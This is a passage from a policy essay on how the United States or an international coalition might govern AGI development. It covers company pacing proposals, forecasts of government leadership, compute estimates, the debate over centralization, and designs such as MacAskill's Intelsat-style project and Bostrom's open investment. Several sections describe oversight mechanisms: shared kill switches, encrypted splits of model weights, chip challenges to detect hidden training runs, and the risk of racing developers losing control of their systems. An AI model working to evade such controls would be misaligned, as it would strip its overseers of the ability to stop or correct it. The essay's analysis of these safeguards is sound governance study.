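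A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It is a task force and will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role is due within 120 days, around the beginning of February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth among its members. Under its reported charter, the task force will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that it lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. Vannevar Bush's first wartime committee also began without an act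 of Congress, but it could pay for research.

### The limits the companies announced

On 30 November the two leading American AI companies asked for stricter limits than the accord contains. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a law covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to slow the most advanced development. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he wants the government to have the power to halt work on a model too powerful to contain easily. He also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest model to train its successors.

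Anthropic has taken smaller steps of its own. It delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage of the essay in which Amodei says the main reasons are the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches human intentions. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants Congress to impose.

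Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR, a nonprofit Anthropic invited to review its internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, losing six weeks of work means losing as much progress as twelve weeks would have produced in 2025.

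Voluntary measures are hard to check from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports much of Amodei's program but complains that the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property.

*People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI, argues for a limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to add safeguards before their systems crossed each new threshold. The essay suggests measuring capability with perplexity, a standard statistic for how well a predictor anticipates text, but it doesn't specify a number for the limit or who would enforce it.

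Four months earlier, in July 2026, more than 1,100 AI workers had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the United States for tools to slow AI development deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to news reports listed in the AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. Szilard's 1945 petition went up through officials who disagreed with it, whereas the AI workers published their letter with their employers' support. That support makes the letter a weak test of staff influence, because the signers were not opposing anything their employers or the government had already decided to do.

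### Who led past innovations

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports on a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The participants assumed that an American developer would, by 2035, build the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold, and estimated the chance that the government would lead the work. To count as the leader, the government had to decide when development started and stopped, and acquire the finished model.

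The average answer was 34 percent, with the experts at 40 percent and the forecasters at 28. They were very unsure, with ranges that ran on average from 11 to 61 percent, and discussion barely changed their estimates. Of the 34 points, they gave 14 to a consortium of laboratories under government leadership and 9 to a contract with one company, so partnerships made up two-thirds of the total. They gave 4 points each to a government laboratory and the takeover of a company partway through, and 3 to legal compulsion of a company.

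Part ownership and oversight do not meet the workshop's definition. Amodei's law would let officials stop a training run, but the company would keep the model, so the forecasters would have counted it as private development.

Before the participants made their final estimates, the organizers showed them 35 American innovations in five classes and the share of each class that the government had led.

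| Class | Led by government | Why AGI might belong in it |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | 78% | It may cost a great deal |
| Ambitious science and engineering projects | 63% | It is hard, and researchers are openly trying to build it |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | It can do both good and harm |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Many industries would use it |
| Past AI developments | 23% | It is AI |

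AGI fits all five descriptions, so the historical share ranges from 23 to 78 percent, depending on which feature one thinks decided who led. The organizers also built a tool that estimates the effect of each feature. With all five classes weighted equally, it gives 59 percent, with a range of 21 to 88. The participants' answer was much lower, which suggests that they gave more weight to the recent dominance of private AI companies or to obstacles in Washington than to the older cases.

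The highest figure is the least relevant to AI today. Governments led most megaprojects partly because few companies could afford them. In 2026, 0.1 percent of GDP is about $30 billion, and Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to invest roughly $725 billion that year, according to figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Cost alone is therefore no longer a reason to expect the state to lead. The lowest figure is a poor guide because most past AI systems cost little and had limited military value, which gave the government less reason to take them over.

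The classes are also small. If the 35 innovations were divided equally among them without overlap, each class would hold seven, and reclassifying one innovation would change that class's share by 14 percentage points. All 35 were eventually built, so the list cannot be used to estimate how often government-led attempts fail.

### What a national project could build

Berg and Ho, of the research group Epoch AI, estimated in July 2025 how large a model an "AI Manhattan Project" could train. They assume that the government starts the project, pools the private sector's computing power, has ample political support, and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program did at its peak. They do not predict that any of this will happen.

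They count the arithmetic operations that a project could perform in one training run, a common measure of a model's scale. Their first estimate assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80 percent of it on hardware, and that chips deliver 30 percent more computing per dollar each year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40 percent of capacity then gives about 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second estimate, based on the growth of Nvidia's chip sales, gives about 3 × 10^29. Their headline figure of 2 × 10^29 by the end of 2027 lies between the two and is about 10,000 times the computing used to train GPT-4.

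The $244 billion is 0.8 percent of GDP, roughly the share that NASA as a whole received at its peak. If spending matched the Manhattan Project's 0.4 percent, or about $122 billion, the first estimate would fall by half.

A training run of this size at a single site would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think that gas plants already planned for 2027 could supply it, especially if the president used the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, much as the AAA rating did for Groves. They say their estimate could be too high for several reasons. For example, a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and developers need trial runs between large increases in scale, which more money cannot always speed up.

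Since they wrote, private spending has grown past their scenario. The four companies' plans for 2026 amount to about 2.4 percent of GDP, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share. That figure overstates spending on AI in the United States, because some of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing and to data centers abroad. Still, $122 billion of government spending would add only about a sixth to what these companies plan to spend.

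The government could combine existing computers into one project. Berg and Ho estimate that this would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power and bring progress forward by about a year. But companies now use many of those computers to serve customers, who would have to go without them during the training run.

### The precedent, part by part

The table compares an AGI project under government leadership with the earlier megaprojects. The ratings are judgments.

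| Part | Earlier projects | US AGI project | Does the precedent carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | State paid; peak near 0.4% of GDP | Four companies plan about 2.4% | Poorly; access to chips matters more |
| Defined end | An explosion, or a crew home from the Moon | No agreed test for AGI | Poorly |
| Customer | The Army or NASA | The state and millions of private users | Only for a system built for the state |
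| People and pay | Wage controls and the draft in wartime | Open competition for researchers | Poorly for a state laboratory |
| Secrecy and theft | Spies took designs but not factories | A thief could take the finished model | Partly; the danger is greater |
| Safety | Best with one lasting, independent authority | No proven design, and pressure to race | Partly |
| Control of use | President and a few advisers | Much the same, unless Congress adds checks | Well, which worries critics |
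| Ending | Projects closed but laboratories stayed | Each model can help build the next | Poorly |

The four arrangements differ most in how easily they could recruit researchers. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and researchers who own stock in a company like that would give up a lot to work for a government salary. Under a partnership they could stay with their employers, as Apollo's contractor staff did. A state laboratory could pay above civil service rates by hiring staff through a contractor, as the national laboratories do, but it would still have to compete with companies like Anthropic for researchers.

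Security is the best argument for more government involvement. Anthropic, a leading AI company, delayed a training run partly because it wanted better protection for the weights. The government could add counterintelligence officers and security clearances. A merged project would also have fewer sites to guard, but a spy like Fuchs, with a legitimate reason to use the model, could steal the whole industry's work at once. Requiring clearances could also drive away researchers, because many at American AI companies were born abroad. The United States lost Qian Xuesen by revoking his clearance.

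The lack of a defined end also affects money and control. OpenAI's proposed limit has the same problem, since Congress cannot write a stopping point into a contract or law until someone puts a number on it.

### One project or several

Centralization means merging a country's AGI efforts into one project. Advocates usually argue that AGI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that China is close behind, that American companies cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their model weights, and that one project would be both faster and more careful than several competing companies. If any of the first three claims is false, the case is much weaker, because the government could accept a slower race or help companies with security instead.

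Of these claims, Hadshar and Davidson (2024) dispute the fourth most directly in *Should there be just one western AGI project?* Merging American companies would end the race among them, but a large national project could convince China to race harder. In the race model described earlier, the two effects could cancel out. If µ = 1 and nobody knows any team's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 choose the same safety level as two teams with an enmity of 1. Hadshar and Davidson also doubt that merging would clearly improve security, because a national project would be a more attractive target for foreign spies.

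Their strongest objection is that centralization would concentrate power, because one project would control everybody's access to the most capable system. If several companies have similar models, a customer refused by one can go to another, and each company can expose the others' mistakes. Defenders can answer that Congress and the courts already restrain the government, and that Congress gave civilians control of the bomb in 1946. But hundreds of thousands of people had to work on the bomb, while officials with an AGI might need the cooperation of very few. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively lean against centralization for this reason.

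In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) respond to the first claim. They argue that if superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner a decisive advantage, and China knew this, China would have strong reasons to attack or sabotage an American project that was about to succeed. A larger advantage would therefore make the race more dangerous. They add that racing makes developers more likely to lose control of their systems, and that the winner could end up with enough power to undermine its own democracy.

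On one account, the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which both would rather hold back but will race if they doubt the other. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back while the other races at 0. Holding back is then the better choice only if a country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone would be worth more than mutual restraint, and each country would race however much it trusted the other. The argument therefore depends on how leaders in Washington and Beijing rank those outcomes, which outsiders cannot observe. It is also weaker if AGI would bring a large but not decisive advantage, because China would then have less reason to risk a war to stop the United States from building it.

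In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion about a national project, although they are more worried about hostile states. They expect rivals to sabotage any country's bid for AI dominance, through cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, and they think this threat can deter everyone from trying. A single site using more electricity than New York City would be an obvious target, and the government could not hide it the way Groves hid Oak Ridge. This deterrence only works if each country can see what the others are building and strike before it is finished. If progress is very fast, or spread over many ordinary data centers, countries may not be able to do either.

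Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects on different grounds. He thinks competition among private developers is a main source of the American lead, and that central control would weaken it. The spending figures support him on funding, since no government program pushed the four companies to spend this much. The concern about theft remains, because companies may spend less on guarding their weights than the country would want. Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison itself, and the table supports her on the defined goal, the customer and the ending.

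*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* discusses which safeguards a project should have if the government centralizes development anyway. The scientists who objected in 1945 had no independent body to appeal to, so these safeguards would need to be in place from the start.

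## An international project to build AGI

Several governments would sponsor and oversee an international AGI project so that no single country controlled the AGI. States have tried to share powerful or expensive technologies before, with mixed success.

### What earlier joint projects show

Roosevelt and Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, after the dispute over American secrecy. Each country promised not to use the atomic bomb against the other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without the other's consent. But the agreement was secret, and most members of Congress did not know of it when they passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred officials from sharing atomic secrets with any other country, including Britain. Britain then built its own bomb, and full cooperation resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

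The Baruch Plan, which the United States put to the United Nations in June 1946, would have given an international authority control of uranium mines and of every plant that could make bomb material. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have given up its bombs only once inspection and control were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. Under the American plan, it would have had to open its territory to inspectors while the United States was still the only country with the bomb. Stalin might have rejected any plan, since his own bomb project already had top priority.

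CERN avoided this problem because its results have little military value. Its convention, which took effect in 1954, rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its findings. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, but each has one vote. An AGI project could copy the payment formula, but it could not publish its model weights without giving the model to everyone.

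Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. Members voted according to how much they had invested. The United States started with 61 percent of the votes and managed the system through Comsat, a company chartered by Congress. A permanent agreement in the 1970s capped any member's share of board votes at 40 percent. Intelsat made money for its members, but the Soviet Union set up a rival, Intersputnik.

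ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in France, illustrates the problems of dividing work among countries. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States supply most of the parts themselves, so that each country's industry learns from the project. Some large sections of the reactor vessel arrived with surfaces too uneven to weld as planned. The partners first expected to start the machine in 2016, but in 2024 its managers proposed starting research in 2034. The estimated cost rose from about €5 billion to more than €20 billion. Fusion is itself difficult, so dividing the work caused only part of the delay.

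### Five designs

The most detailed design for an international AGI project is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which uses Intelsat as its model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. Other governments and large companies could buy in later. Members would need the project's approval to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, about fifty times the computing used for GPT-4.

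In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI and that people and governments everywhere be able to buy shares in them. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership of companies with the United States and its allies. The partnership would move the largest training runs to heavily guarded facilities. An international agency would check how each country regulates AI, and countries that failed to comply could not import advanced chips.

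Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI.

Europeans have used the phrase "CERN for AI" for several plans. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, applied it to a plan to put €20 billion into very large data centers that researchers and companies could share. These data centers would give Europe computing power but would not by themselves create a joint AGI project.

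| Design | Members | Votes | Who builds | Who holds the weights | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others can buy in | By investment, with 52% for the US | Companies under contract | Founders hold encrypted parts | Kill switches; no AI trade with states that break the rules |
| Bostrom's open global investment | Investors from any country | By shares, some with extra votes | One or more companies | The companies | Host country's laws; possibly kill switches |
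| Belfield's allied partnership | US and allies | US leads | Governments and companies | Guarded facilities | Access to advanced chips |
| MAGIC | States that sign | Collective control | One laboratory | The laboratory | Ban on all other advanced AI development |
| European CERN for AI | European states, perhaps with partners | Varies by plan | Researchers and companies | Varies by plan | None over outsiders |

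### A vote under MacAskill's rules

MacAskill would give the United States 52 percent of the shares and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. He would reserve 10 percent for countries that stay out of the project but follow its rules, and offer the remaining 23 percent to later investors. Companies could own shares but not vote.

Ordinary board decisions, such as where to build a data center, need a simple majority. With 52 percent of the votes, the United States can approve a site even if every other member objects.

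Releasing a new model is a major decision, which requires two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States therefore needs the support of at least five other founders and another 14.7 percent of the votes. If all eight other founders agree, they and the United States have 67 percent of the votes, just enough. If even one of the larger founders refuses, the United States needs votes from later investors. Any four founders can block the release, and so can the United States alone, because everyone else has only 48 percent of the votes.

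The result changes if only voting shares count toward the total. Before any later investors join, the United States would hold 52 of the founders' 67 points, or 78 percent. Even counting the 10 percent reserved for outside countries, it would hold 67.5 percent, still more than two-thirds. The only check on it would then be the rule requiring six founders. MacAskill's draft treaty omits that rule, so the United States could at first release a model over the objections of all its allies.

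### Would the United States join?

Arguments for joining include shared costs, access to foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the members split that sum by their shares, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other founders together $150 billion. The allies' $150 billion would be a modest saving for the United States, since four American companies already plan to invest nearly five times as much in a single year.

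The allies could also apply pressure. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold ASML's chip-printing machines or threaten to sell them to China. MacAskill admits that such threats look unlikely today but thinks they would become more plausible if leaders believed AGI was close. He thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which would give them less reason to share control.

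The United States needed foreign members for Intelsat because a satellite telephone network is useful only if there are people in other countries to call. An international AGI project would lack this advantage, since an American AGI would work without foreign members.

Bostrom's design would require the least change, because companies already lead the field and some sell shares to the public, as Anthropic has since November. The condition the US government would find hardest to accept is the promise not to nationalize them. MAGIC would require the United States to shut down the most advanced projects at its leading companies, and its proposers did not try to show that this was politically feasible. European governments could pursue their own plans without the United States.

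### Could the United States break away?

Half of the data centers in MacAskill's proposal would be on American soil, so he adds two safeguards. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founding country a part, and no one could decrypt them unless at least two-thirds of those countries agreed.

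In the shared kill switch Bostrom describes, each country would have a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centers, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, the data centers would shut down if six countries stopped sending them, so no single country could stop the project.

These safeguards are weakest when they are most needed. Computers ordinarily need the decrypted weights to run a model, so whoever controls the building might be able to copy them. American engineers could also try to remove the switch. If each founder counts equally, the other eight could agree to decrypt the weights without the United States, and Washington would be unlikely to accept that rule.

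The Quebec Agreement failed without any such seizure, because Congress passed a law that conflicted with it. Congress would find it harder to ignore a public treaty approved by the Senate, although under American law a later act of Congress can override a treaty. Bostrom relies more on investors, because wealthy and influential Americans who own shares would have a reason to oppose a government takeover. That protection would be weakest in a national emergency, when a president could claim that security mattered more than their property.

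### What happens to countries left out?

MacAskill would offer benefits to countries that do not join but agree not to train large models without permission. They could buy AI services cheaply and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. These non-members would also divide the 10 percent of shares, half equally and half by population. If 180 countries qualified, one with 1 percent of their combined population would get about 0.08 percent of the project. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade.

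China could buy in as an ordinary member, and MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly to make that easier. But his plan has the same sequencing problem as the Baruch Plan. China would have to give up its largest training runs while an American-controlled project continued, in return for promises about how members would use the result.

Whether China would accept depends partly on how it sees the race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it. If this is right, a coalition formed to win a monopoly could push China into racing.

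Belfield's design uses control over the supply of chips to put pressure on outsiders. Nuclear export controls cover goods that each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. He also describes how auditors could detect secret training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late answer could mean that the chip is busy with an unreported run. Belfield concedes that his approach would be much less compelling if developers found ways to train powerful models with far less computing power or across scattered sites. China's effort to make its own advanced chips could also weaken it.

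*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes halting dangerous AI advances while keeping today's safe uses. A halt avoids the question of who controls a shared AGI. But it would still have to work against countries that refused to sign, so, like MAGIC, it would need inspections.

### Bureaucracy, leaks and concentrated power

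Critics expect a committee of governments to be slower than a company, and ITER's record supports them. To avoid this, MacAskill would let the United States make everyday decisions and give its partners a say over only a few important ones, such as releasing a model or setting the limits on its behavior. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes this as the core of the plan. Intelsat suggests that it can work, since a single American company managed the system while many governments owned it. But this arrangement makes the project run more smoothly by giving the allies less control.

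More members also mean more people who could leak secrets. Bostrom thinks this is a serious weakness of any CERN for AGI, which would draw staff from many countries. Limiting the founders to close allies would reduce the risk but not remove it. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, came to the Manhattan Project with the British mission, and the Americans relied on Britain's assurance that he was trustworthy. Splitting the stored weights among member countries would help against a thief in one country, but not against a researcher with access to the running model.

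The most serious objection is that a successful monopoly would concentrate power. Forethought accepts that if AI progress became fast enough, the first AGI project could become a de facto world government. MacAskill thinks several democracies would restrain one another better than one would restrain itself. He proposes a temporary treaty, with permanent arrangements due by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. But the members would negotiate those arrangements after one of them had gained most of the votes and half the data centers.

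Bostrom argues that selling shares worldwide would spread benefits and influence more fairly than an American state project, which would exclude about 96 percent of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates 0.96 for the state project and 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. Both distributions are extremely unequal, and his design allows some shares to carry 1,000 votes each. If a company issued a million ordinary shares and a thousand special shares, the special shareholders would receive 0.1 percent of the profits and have half the votes.

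### Where diplomacy stands

Governments are discussing warnings and safety tests, which is far less than building AGI together. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two sides planned to share testing methods and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious AI incidents. In early December it was still unclear whether the dialogue had held a formal session.

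Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government included this in a written statement. The Chinese account was more general. The state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese users rent in other countries.

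About 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on 13 October asking for an international body on AI. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containing AI models that can carry out cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. The scientists also wanted developers to keep new frontier models disconnected from outside networks at first. They did not ask governments to build AGI jointly. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

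Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had already suggested an international "technology stability board" to regulate the testing and release of models (Riehl, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Even close allies depend on Washington's permission for access to American technology. Two days before the scientists published their letter, the Trump administration lifted a block that had stopped American laboratories from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to their models for safety tests. The block had again cut Britain off from American technology, although the tests could also have made Americans safer.
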